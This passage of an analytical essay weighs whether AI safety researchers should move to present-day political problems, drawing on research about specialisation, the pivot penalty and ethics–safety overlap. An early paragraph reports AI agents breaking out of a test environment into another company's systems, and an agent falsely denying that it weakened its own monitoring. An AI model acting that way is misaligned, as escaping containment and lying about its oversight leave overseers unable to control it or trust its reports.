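Part of the limit then shifts to computing power. Tadepalli gave AI's help less credit for Anthropic's speed-up than METR did, and attributed much of the speed-up to the company's use of more computing power for research. The same chip can also run a safety experiment and then help design a vaccine, whereas a researcher would need retraining. In the short run, computing power is therefore closer than researchers are to the fixed pool that critics describe. Inside an AI company, though, a safety experiment mostly takes chips away from work on more capable models. Companies can add chips by building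 more data centres, but critics object to those too.

People must also still choose the questions and check the answers. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, 80 for coding and experiments and 20 for choosing the question and checking the results. If AI takes over the 80 hours, she can finish five projects in the same 100 hours. Faster AI can't raise that number unless it takes over some of the other 20 hours. If the AI's work is hard to trust and she needs 40 hours per project instead of 20, she can finish only two and a half.

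Checking already takes a lot of skilled time. TNW reports that after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating with two METR researchers. METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress took far longer. AI can do some of this checking, but somebody has to check its work too, since one of OpenAI's agents falsely denied having weakened its own monitoring.

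Funders have a similar problem, since AI makes grant proposals easy to write but people still decide which ones deserve money. In September, Coefficient invited proposals for new AI safety organisations, and it automatically filters out any that appear to be AI-generated.

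## Limited attention, specialisation and the cost of changing subject

A cause can recruit more people, but each of them has only one working life. Critics such as Calo infer that people shouldn't spend scarce attention on speculative dangers. Defenders of AI safety conclude from the same fact that different people should work on different problems.

They argue that one person can follow only a few subjects closely, and that getting good at any of them takes years. Someone who switches each year to whatever looks most urgent never gets good at anything. But a society of specialists can cover thousands of problems by dividing them up, so each person's limited attention is no reason for everyone to work on the most urgent one. For example, if every doctor specialised in heart disease because it kills the most people, there would be no doctors trained to set broken legs.

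This is a good answer to anyone who thinks all researchers should work on poverty because poverty is worse. It leaves open whether AI safety should be one of the specialties, and how many people should choose it.

### What attention costs

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay that information consumes attention, so a wealth of it creates "a poverty of attention", just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) quotes the essay at length. Most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it. Simon told friends to include their reading time when working out what their newspaper cost them. For someone who values an hour at $40, a $3 paper that takes an hour to read costs $43.

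Following the friend's advice would take up the researcher's time even before she changed jobs. To choose sensibly among poverty, policing, elections and public health, she has to learn something about each. If she spent five hours a week learning about each of eight problems, she would fill a forty-hour week and have no time left to work on any of them.

Simon also explained that a new department or computer system saves an organisation's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. Specialists can do the same for a society, as when a hundred safety researchers read thousands of papers and a minister reads their ten-page summary. By the same test, a researcher who posts alarming predictions every day uses up other people's attention. The argument from specialisation therefore supports safety research much more strongly than it supports publicity about extinction.

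### Surgeons, paediatricians and historians

Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* with the division of labour, which he credited with most of the improvement in workers' output. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published 1992) gives the example of surgery. A specialist surgeon does better than a doctor who operates occasionally, because she gets more practice and has more reason to study surgical technique.

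Smith thought the size of the market limited how far people specialised. Becker and Murphy think the limit is more often the cost of coordinating the specialists. In their model, each member of a larger team works on a narrower task and so becomes better at it, but the team also loses more to misunderstandings, shirking and disputes.

Suppose that in a team of *n* people the gain per person is √*n* and the coordination cost per person is *n*/10. After costs, someone working alone produces 0.9 units. The best team size is 25, at which each person produces 2.5 units, while in a team of 100 the costs cancel the gain. If new knowledge doubles the gains from specialising, the best size rises to 100. Becker and Murphy therefore expect people to specialise more as knowledge grows. They report that probably no more than 15 per cent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared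 with over 75 per cent of American physicians by the time they wrote.

Some people stay fairly general because work divided among specialists is harder to coordinate. Most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. Historians who each covered only a few years of the past would know those years better, but they would constantly need one another's help to explain what happened.

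A hospital whose diagnostic software gives strange answers may not know whether the cause is biased data or a system that has learned the wrong goal, and it won't want to hire two experts who never speak to each other. That is a reason to have some people who understand both AI ethics and AI safety, but not for everyone in one field to move to the other.

### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”* that specialisation is also a response to the growth of knowledge. Each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors can study for longer or master a narrower field, but those with narrower expertise depend more on teams. In the published version (2009), Jones uses the same mechanism to explain why doctorates have lengthened and academics collaborate more.

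If Jones is right, changing subject gets harder over time, because a newcomer has more to learn and her old expertise covers less of the new field. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* objects that a discovery often replaces what people knew before, so the next generation may have less to learn. Chemistry students, for example, can skip phlogiston theory.

The objection seems to fit AI safety fairly well. A researcher who learned to test chatbots in 2022 has had to relearn much of the job for agents that work unsupervised. Her expertise loses value quickly even if she stays, so she gives up less by leaving. But the subjects the friend recommends are mostly older. Electoral law and development economics have decades of cases and data, much of it still in use, so moving into them from AI safety may be harder than moving the other way.

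### A comparative-advantage example

Suppose that in a year researcher S can produce either 10 units of safety work or 6 units of policy work on present problems, while researcher P can produce either 2 units of safety work or 4 of policy work. They can divide the work in four ways.

| S works on | P works on | Units of safety work | Units of policy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 12 | 0 |
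| Safety | Policy | 10 | 4 |
| Policy | Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Policy | Policy | 0 | 10 |

S is better than P at both jobs, but P has a *comparative advantage* in policy, which means that P gives up less of other work to do it. S gives up 10 units of safety work to produce 6 of policy, or 1.67 units for each unit of policy, while P gives up only half a unit.

If S works on safety and P on policy, moving S to policy gains 6 units of policy work and loses 10 of safety work. The move makes sense only if a unit of policy work is worth more than 1.67 units of safety work. If it is worth less than half a unit of safety work, P should move to safety. Between those values, both should stay where they are.

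Suppose the friend insists on 6 units of policy work. The two researchers could swap jobs, which would produce 6 units of policy work and 2 of safety work. Or S could spend a third of the year helping P, which would also produce 6 units of policy work but leave 6.67 of safety work.

This doesn't refute a critic who values policy work highly. If a unit of policy work is worth 3 units of safety work, moving S gains the equivalent of 18 units of safety work and loses 10, so S should move. Comparative advantage only determines how much more valuable policy work has to be to justify the move.

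The required value rises if S has to retrain. Suppose S produces nothing for two years and then 6 units of policy work a year. Over ten years, S would produce 48 units of policy work instead of 100 units of safety work, so a policy unit has to be worth 2.08 safety units. Over four years, the totals are 12 and 40, and a policy unit has to be worth 3.33. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years, including poverty experts considering a move into AI safety, therefore have a reason to keep doing what they already do well.

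Becker and Murphy think people mostly acquire comparative advantages by specialising rather than being born with them. S may be good at safety work only because S has done it for ten years. So the figure of 1.67 is a guide to what S should do now, but a student can't use it to decide which subject to learn.

### Measuring the pivot penalty

*Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on what researchers lose by changing subject. *Nature* published it in 2025 as *The pivot penalty in research*. The main analysis covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million American patents from 1985 to 2015, according to a Nature Asia press release (2025).

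Hill and colleagues measure how far a paper departs from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cites with those the author cited over the previous three years. They treat each set of citations as a vector, with one number per journal, and define the size of the pivot as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one that cites none of them scores 1.

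Suppose a researcher's recent papers cite journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and the new paper cites B four times and a new journal, C, three times. The dot product of the two vectors is 40 × 4 = 160 and their lengths are 50 and 5, so the cosine is 160/250, or 0.64, and the pivot is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Patents don't cite journals consistently enough for this, so Hill and colleagues used the technology codes of the earlier patents that each patent cites.

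A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4 per cent were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those furthest away. For patents, the figures were 8.0 and 3.8 per cent. The decline appeared in 93 per cent of the 154 scientific fields and became steeper over five decades.

Weaker researchers may change subject more often, which could explain some of this gap. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the gap was smaller but still large. A researcher's closest papers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than the rest of that person's work, and the furthest were 1.8 points less likely.

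A newcomer might also write equally good papers that nobody in the new field notices. To test this, the researchers compared papers that the same person published in the same journal, which presumably had similar readers. The penalty shrank, but most of it remained. They also found that papers far from an author's earlier work tended to combine knowledge in unusual ways but made less use of combinations well established in the field. This suggests that the newcomers had fresh ideas but didn't know the subject well enough.

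Hill and colleagues found that outsiders do not make up for this with the occasional brilliant discovery that people often hope for. The papers furthest from their authors' earlier work were even rarer among the top 0.1 per cent than among ordinary hits.

### Researchers who moved to COVID-19

The pandemic tested the friend's advice on a large scale, because an urgent new problem drew in researchers from many fields. They moved unusually far, with a median pivot of 0.82 for papers on COVID-19 in 2020, compared with 0.60 for other papers that year.

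Nature Asia's release reports two opposing effects. Papers on COVID-19 generally had more impact than others, because so many people wanted information about the disease. But the further researchers had moved from their earlier subjects, the less impact their papers had. The pandemic also makes it easier to attribute the lower impact to the distance itself, because researchers moved in response to an outside event and not only because their own work was going badly.

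Both sides can use this result. People can benefit from moving to urgent problems, as the friend hopes, and a virologist probably gave up little by moving to a new virus. A physicist who did the same had to learn much more, and may have repeated what epidemiologists already knew. The pandemic is also a poor guide to poverty or electoral reform, where no sudden shortage of information makes readers grateful for a newcomer's first paper.

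### What it takes to move a scientist

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gives most of its grants to projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also sets money aside for topics it chooses, such as new technologies for studying the microbes in the human body. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these targeted grants to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies.

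If changing topic had no drawbacks, scientists would keep applying for the targeted money until the expected return from applying was no higher than for an ordinary grant. Myers found that it remained higher, which suggests that many scientists thought the change of topic wasn't worth the extra money. He also examined about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call for proposals, and only about one in 1,800 led to an application. Money made scientists more likely to apply, but the closeness of the topic to their earlier work mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the closest 1 per cent had roughly 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile.

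In the paper's online appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys would be a close next project, and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. The NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding to make the average project as attractive as the close one. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so a 10 per cent rise in expected funding changes the closeness of a scientist's next project by only about 1 per cent.

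Going from one monkey vaccine to another is a far smaller change than leaving AI for electoral reform. But the cost that Myers measured includes equipment and scientists' preferences as well as lost research. In biomedicine, a piece of equipment often costs over $100,000. If a virologist turns down a new topic because she prefers the old one, the funder has to pay more to persuade her, but she might do the new work well. An AI researcher also has less equipment to replace, since the same chips can test a model for bias or for deception.

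Myers also found that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for them. On average, applicants for targeted grants and other applicants had published similar numbers of papers as main author before applying (17.3 and 17.5). The applicants for targeted grants published more afterwards (10.3 versus 9.0), but these averages alone don't show why.

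This gives the critics a reason to advertise well-paid posts on present problems and see who applies. People who can move easily, or who already want to, are more likely to respond than people who would lose a great deal by moving. Advising everyone in AI safety to leave doesn't sort researchers this way.

It is less certain that people stay in their new subjects. Myers (2019), describing an earlier draft in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, wrote that the change in winners' research faded after four to five years, but in his 2024 slides he wrote that it lasts. Some changes may also be superficial. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares European and American programmes and finds that the programmes changed the projects they funded more than the research scientists later published. A safety researcher could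 similarly describe her project as work on fraud and carry on much as before.

Myers said in 2019 that almost no major science funder paid researchers just to change subject. BlueDot Impact now does this for people moving into AI safety, and critics who want people to leave the field could do the same.

### Citations and social value

All these measures rely on citations, which don't measure social value. A report on cash payments to poor families may do a great deal of good if one finance minister reads it, even if no academic ever cites it. Hill and colleagues partly address this by looking beyond academic citations. Inventors were 43 per cent less likely to cite the papers furthest from their authors' earlier work than the closest ones, and the stock market valued the furthest patents 29 per cent lower than the closest. But a company's share price is a weak measure of how much an invention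 helps poor people.

The difference in value between subjects can also be larger than the pivot penalty. Suppose a hit paper on malaria does ten times as much good as one on AI safety. An AI safety researcher whose chance of a hit falls from 7.4 to 2.2 per cent would still do about three times as much good, on average, by moving to malaria. For someone who thinks a hit on AI safety does ten times as much good as one on malaria, the penalty is a further reason to stay.

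*Nature* responded to the findings with an editorial. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that the editorial called for institutions to encourage people who explore new fields. A field may well benefit from newcomers' unusual ideas even if most of their papers do badly.

Changing subject can also protect a scientist's career. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) examines American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China and then had trouble getting funding as US–China relations worsened. Those who kept their old topics lost more funding than comparable scientists without such links, while those who switched did not. This finding measures the benefit to the scientists and may be a poor guide to the value of their new research, but it shows that when a subject loses support,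 scientists can lose less funding by changing subject than by staying.

The pivot data also end before AI systems could explain an unfamiliar field to a newcomer or write most of her code, which may have made changing fields easier. However, FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published over three times as many articles, but AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Nobody seems to have measured the pivot penalty for people who work with the AI systems of 2026.

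### Beginners, veterans and neighbouring fields

A student with no earlier research has no specialism to leave. She faces years of training whichever subject she picks, so the difficulty of changing subject hardly affects her choice. For her, the dispute is almost entirely about which work does more good.

The evidence about people already in research is less consistent. Hill and colleagues found a strong penalty for changing subject even very early in a career, and a slightly stronger one later. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that a biomedical researcher who becomes more specialised by one standard deviation gets about 26 per cent more citations per paper, but that this reward shrinks with experience. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive scientists switched topics less than average during their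 first 12 years and more than average after that. This pattern doesn't show that switching late makes scientists more productive, because young scientists may switch when their first subject isn't working out, and older ones may have assistants who know the new subject.

Distance between subjects probably matters more than age. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) treats the movement of scientists as a transport problem, like moving goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost. For scientists, the total to minimise is how much they have to learn, and the best plan may move many of them to nearby subjects.

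Suppose a country wants one more expert on electoral law. It could spend five years retraining a safety researcher. Or the safety researcher could spend six months learning to audit AI products for fraud, an auditor with legal training could spend six months moving into consumer law, and a consumer lawyer could spend a year moving into electoral law. The three moves take two years of training in total, and nobody has to start again. These figures are invented. The plan also needs somebody to organise three job changes instead of one, and the moves get harder as more people make them, because the first to go are usually those who find it easiest.

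### Whether the present division is right

A safety researcher may know that she can produce 10 units of safety work or 6 of policy work, but her training doesn't equip her to judge what a unit of each is worth. She may also overrate her own field. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers, and after ten years they have colleagues, a reputation and a salary that depend on the subject. The same is true of people who study biased software. Specialists are therefore the right people to ask which safety methods work, but funders shouldn't rely on them alone to decide how much safety research the world needs.

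Specialisation explains why researchers stay in their fields, but it doesn't show that they are in the right ones, since they would stay in a useless field too. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a national survey of American researchers to estimate how productive the researchers thought they were, and calculated that dividing the current budget more efficiently could be worth billions of dollars. But much of the gain would come from identifying talented scientists, not from moving money between subjects.

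Acemoglu sided with the critics in 2021, but his 2011 model of how scientists choose subjects, summarised in Myers's slides, gives some support to the other side. In the model, one technology is useful now and another may become useful later. A scientist who improves the second gets paid only if demand switches to it before anyone overtakes her. If demand switches after she has been overtaken, society still gains from her work, because whoever overtook her built on it. If demand has a 10 per cent chance of switching and she has a 50 per cent chance of being overtaken first, she has a 5 per cent chance of being paid, while society has a 10 per cent chance of benefiting. Scientists left to themselves will therefore do too little work on technologies that aren't needed yet.

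That is a reason to keep some people working on dangers that haven't arrived. It is weaker for AI safety than it was ten years ago, because donors now pay safety researchers in advance, whether or not the danger appears. Myers adds that scientists who are stuck in an unfashionable field, or who disagree about the future, also help correct the shortage. If AI becomes as dangerous as safety researchers fear, people will be glad that some of those researchers ignored the advice to move.

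### Who could move cheaply

AI research loses the most when experienced researchers who supervise others change subject. When one of them leaves for electoral reform, the field loses her research and also the beginners she would have trained. A critic who wants to persuade such a researcher to move needs to show that the new work is several times as valuable as the old.

Many others would lose less by changing subject. Someone who tests language models for deception could test them for fraud without having to learn much. Accountants and fundraisers could move to almost any field. Nearly half of the people in AI safety work on policy or advocacy, and some of them know more about parliaments than about AI. That knowledge would be useful in a campaign on housing or voting rights.

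People who haven't entered the field yet are even easier to redirect. The fund grantmaking.ai turned down most of the applications it received in 2026. Some of those applicants will find other funding for safety work, but many presumably have little expertise to lose by choosing another subject. A critic with jobs to offer could start by recruiting them.

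## Where work on present harms and on long-term risk overlaps or conflicts

Some work on AI already reduces both present harms and long-term risk, so it doesn't need redirecting. Other work helps with one but uses time or money that could have gone to the other, and a few measures against one danger make another worse.

### Sorting the cases

Scott Alexander's distinction between complements and substitutes applies to research and laws as well as to worries.

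| Work | Use against present harms | Use against loss of control | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying how models reach their outputs | Can show that a loan model relies on race | Can show that a model is hiding its aims | Mostly complements |
| Outside audits | Find biased or unreliable products | Find dangerous abilities | Complements, until auditors run short of time |
| Incident reporting | Reveals repeated harm to customers | Reveals systems that exceed their permissions | Complements, if the law covers both |
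| Liability for damage | Compensates victims and encourages care | Encourages some care | Weak complements |
| Cleaning bias out of training data | Reduces some discrimination | Probably none | Substitutes |
| Drafting time for one AI bill | Can go to clauses on discrimination | Can go to clauses on catastrophe | Substitutes |
| Better pay for people who label data | Helps those workers | None | Neither |

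*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. It found that both fields study how models work inside, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, and how governments should oversee AI. But researchers in the two fields often want different things from this work. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on, while a safety researcher wants to monitor and control the model. A tool that helps an engineer spot a suspicious signal inside the model may be no use to the applicant.

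Testing AI models for present harms and testing them for long-term risks can support each other and still compete for time. Suppose an auditor needs 100 hours to get access to a company's model and learn how it works, 50 hours to test it for bias and 50 to test it for dangerous abilities. Two separate audits take 300 hours, and a joint one takes 200, so each cause strengthens the case for the other when a legislature decides whether to require audits. Once the auditor has access, though, every extra hour spent on bias leaves an hour less for dangerous abilities.

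Liability works best when a harm leaves a victim who can sue, and extinction would leave nobody. Even when victims can sue, liability can give a company far too little reason to take care. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion.

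Cleaning data to reduce present harms takes effort away from work on long-term risk only under some conditions. An engineer who is removing racist text, for example, helps with both if she can remove instructions for making pathogens at the same time.

Safeguards against different present harms can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that some methods for making language models less toxic have biased the models against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that training a model both to resist tampering and to protect people's private data is harder than training it to do just one.

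### Whether to release a model openly

Publishing a powerful model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is a harder case. Once a company publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, check it for bias and adapt it to a local language. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the weights back. A company that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse and withdraw the model, but it also decides who may use it and at what price.

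According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, safety researchers mostly treat open models as a source of misuse, while ethics researchers ask who controls AI and who can afford it. But misuse includes present harms such as fraud, and control over AI can be an existential risk. If one company or government gained lasting control of the most powerful AI, the result could be a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. So whether someone cares only about present harms or only about existential risk, they still have to weigh openness against control.

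Suppose a company can publish a model now, in a year, or never. Once published, the model would save 300 lives a year in clinics that can't afford the closed version. It would also raise the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. A year's delay would give governments time to prepare vaccines, which would halve that extra risk. The table shows the lives saved over five years minus the expected deaths, for three levels of the extra risk without a delay.

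| | 0.05 percentage points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +1,000 | −500 | −2,500 |
| Publish in a year | +950 | +200 | −800 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each option is best in one column. These figures are invented and don't include the harm of concentrating power. If each year of keeping the model closed did as much harm as 300 deaths, never publishing would score −1,500 in every column. Publishing in a year would score −1,100 in the last column and become the best choice there.

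Much also depends on whether the delay leads to better defences. If it doesn't, publishing in a year scores −800 in the middle column before counting the harm of concentrated power, so delaying is worse than publishing at once. If an equally capable model is already public, publishing another adds little risk. People can investigate both questions without agreeing on whether present or future harms matter more.

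Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya, who concluded in 2019 that the risks depend on what researchers release, when and to whom. As an intermediate option, a company could keep a model's weights but let universities and regulators examine the model under supervision. They could then check it for bias, but the clinics would still depend on the company.

### The argument from human frailty

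Some critics think the overlap is nearly complete. They argue that AI could cause a catastrophe only if people were reckless, greedy or badly governed, and that people should correct those failings anyway. Swoboda and colleagues call this the *argument from human frailty*.

1. AI poses an existential risk only if people fail in some way.
2. If so, people can minimise the risk by correcting the relevant failings.
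3. People have good reasons to correct those failings even if there is no existential risk.
4. If correcting the failings minimises the risk and is worth doing anyway, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
5. Therefore there is little need to spend much on them.

The relevant failings include designers' carelessness, users' misplaced trust and regulators' short-sightedness. Better political institutions would correct some of these, so the argument supports the friend's case.

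Swoboda and colleagues doubt that every AI catastrophe would require a human failing. Several research groups might each publish harmless results that become dangerous when combined, or AI systems might make the dangerous discovery themselves. A defender of the first premise can answer that failing to foresee the combination, or delegating research carelessly, is also a human failing. But then every disaster involving technology counts as a human failing, and the premise can no longer be used to identify what to correct.

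The second premise is weaker than it looks. A house fire needs oxygen, but people don't prevent fires by removing the oxygen from bedrooms. Suppose each of 100 laboratories independently has a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous lapse each year. The chance of at least one lapse in a year is then 63 per cent. If every laboratory halves its own chance, the overall figure falls only to 39 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, each laboratory would have to become about 100 times as reliable.

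Engineers usually deal with human error by designing machines that tolerate it, such as a train that brakes automatically when the driver passes a red signal. Some AI safety research has the same purpose. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may be unable to correct their failings well enough, and that humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligence. They point out that Hinton and Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong.

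They also deny that the need to correct the failings justifies spending little on takeover scenarios. Researchers may have to study those scenarios to find out which failings matter most. For example, a regulator who wants to prevent reckless delegation to AI needs to know which tasks are dangerous to delegate. The argument gives safety researchers a good reason to support better regulation and more careful companies, but it doesn't make their research unnecessary.

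### Political decay as a route to catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives political failure a larger role. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking over, that causes extinction or permanent decline. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

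Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance discourages dissent. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

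One objection is that humanity has survived and recovered from past collapses of civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. This is a good reason to think a collapse would spread. But societies kept functioning through COVID-19 and largely recovered, so the example does little to show that a collapse would be permanent.

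Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers should look for early warning signs and build simulations. This research programme is sensible, but it doesn't yet provide a probability.

If accumulative risk is real, the two causes partly overlap. A researcher who protects elections from manipulation may also be reducing existential risk, and the friend's advice may be good even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. But a critic who accepts this cannot dismiss existential risk merely for being speculative, because an accumulative collapse also has no past cases to count and depends on a long chain of events.

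Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, make the more modest claim that near-term problems affect how vulnerable society will be to advanced AI. A government that has lost its citizens' trust would struggle to enforce a safety law even if it passed one. Safety researchers therefore have a reason to care about politics even if politics alone could not end civilisation.

The researcher still has to choose how to spend her year, because some work addresses only decisive risks or only accumulative ones. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control, as with nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks call for many bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find. Kasirzadeh proposes using both, but the two could conflict if a central authority used its powers for surveillance, which is one of the disruptions in the 2040 story.

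Vredenburgh draws on the same distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* and argues that a philosophical model of how humanity might survive AI needs to allow for more ways a catastrophe could happen.

### Who works with whom

Although the work of the two fields overlaps a great deal, safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own field. Among researchers with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent.

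The overall figure is higher than either camp's own figure because each cross-camp collaboration counts against both camps but only once in the overall total. The percentages imply that for every 100 collaborations between the camps, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1 per cent, stayed within a camp. If the same people had chosen co-authors at random, about half of the collaborations would have stayed within a camp.

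This calculation uses only two groups, but just over half of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record that matched keywords from both fields. It seems to have left these authors out or assigned each of them to one side. The separation between specialists is real, but the figure gives little information about the many researchers with mixed records.

The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, account for 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors have many co-authors, rather than from the divide. A clearer sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship links of each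 other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar gap in what the papers discuss. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. It classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged and only 59 papers as building a real connection. The researchers' own scores agreed only moderately with the model's at first, and agreement improved after they read its reasons and changed some of their scores. Being classed as disengaged is also not necessarily a fault, since a paper on a software fault, for example, has no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination.

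Still, some useful cooperation is probably not happening. None of the 59 connecting papers dealt with making models resist tampering, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did, so few people are probably studying how protection against tampering affects privacy or fairness. Roytburg and Miller suggest tests that require a model both to withstand attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. They also want conferences to use mixed panels of reviewers, and auditors to use safety researchers' tools for looking inside models.

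Co-authorship patterns can't show that safety research has crowded out ethics research. If 200 physicists moved into AI safety and wrote papers only with safety researchers, the two fields would look further apart, although ethics would have lost nobody. The fields would look closer together if 200 ethics researchers moved into safety and kept writing with their old colleagues, even though ethics would have lost 200 people. To measure crowding out, someone would need to know what safety researchers would otherwise have worked on.

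### Proposals for joint work

People proposed ways to bring the two sides together well before anyone measured the gap between them. Baum (2016) wanted AI researchers to value benefits to society above technical progress for its own sake, which would help with both present harms and long-term risks. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected.

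Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, blamed part of the conflict on the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme they are. For example, today's products that collect large amounts of data may change what people expect of privacy for generations. Researchers may neglect this long-term effect of present technology because it fits neither label.

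Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a dispute in which the two sides were arguing about different claims. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey suggesting that experts didn't expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend that researchers state their assumptions openly, which would have made this misunderstanding easier to avoid.

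Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend evaluating particular risks separately from the politics of risk. Whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, for example, is a separate question from whether a company gains influence by warning about it. They expect people to keep disagreeing about exact probabilities.

Stix and Maas offer the most practical proposal, the *incompletely theorized agreement*, which they take from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. This suits urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement is hard to resolve. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible.

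They also give historical examples of the effects of unity and division. Scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in 1975 to set shared standards for recombinant DNA research. Opponents of missile defences helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. A public quarrel among nanotechnologists in 2003 may have reduced their field's influence. Three cases are too few to show that unity usually works. The opponents of missile defences also largely agreed on concrete policies, while the two AI camps agree on only some.

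Laws requiring outside audits are a promising area of agreement, because people worried about bias and people worried about extinction can both support them. Once such a law is in force, though, they will disagree about what to test. If an auditor has 50 hours left after getting access to a model, the first group will want to test for discrimination and the second for dangerous abilities.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the conflict to disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, which evidence could narrow. They also find a difference in values, with people in AI safety tending to want to protect the greatest number, including future generations, and people in AI ethics tending to put those who bear the heaviest burdens first. They suggest testing disputed claims wherever possible and giving different departments responsibility for different concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone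 point out that someone who gives priority to the worst off is likely to work on social justice whatever they think about uncertain, extreme risks.

Better communication won't remove that difference. A government can spare researchers from arguing over every grant by creating separate departments for present harms and long-term risk, but it still has to decide how much money each department gets.

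## Whether a pause in AI research would help with political problems

The researcher's friend also wants AI research to stop until politics is in better order. The most sensible version is a *pause*, a deliberate halt or delay in the work that makes AI more capable, for a set time or until some condition is met. A pause could help politics by freeing people and money for political problems, or by giving institutions time to prepare for what AI will do to jobs, the law and the balance of power.

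### Who would be free to work on politics

If governments stopped companies from training larger models, machine-learning engineers and the people who build and run data centres would have less work. Most of them could keep their jobs, because companies could still make their existing models cheaper and turn them into products. Those who left would probably take other well-paid technical jobs, as many young physicists did after Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider. Few of them know much about housing law or election campaigns, and they would lose a good deal by moving so far from their own subject.

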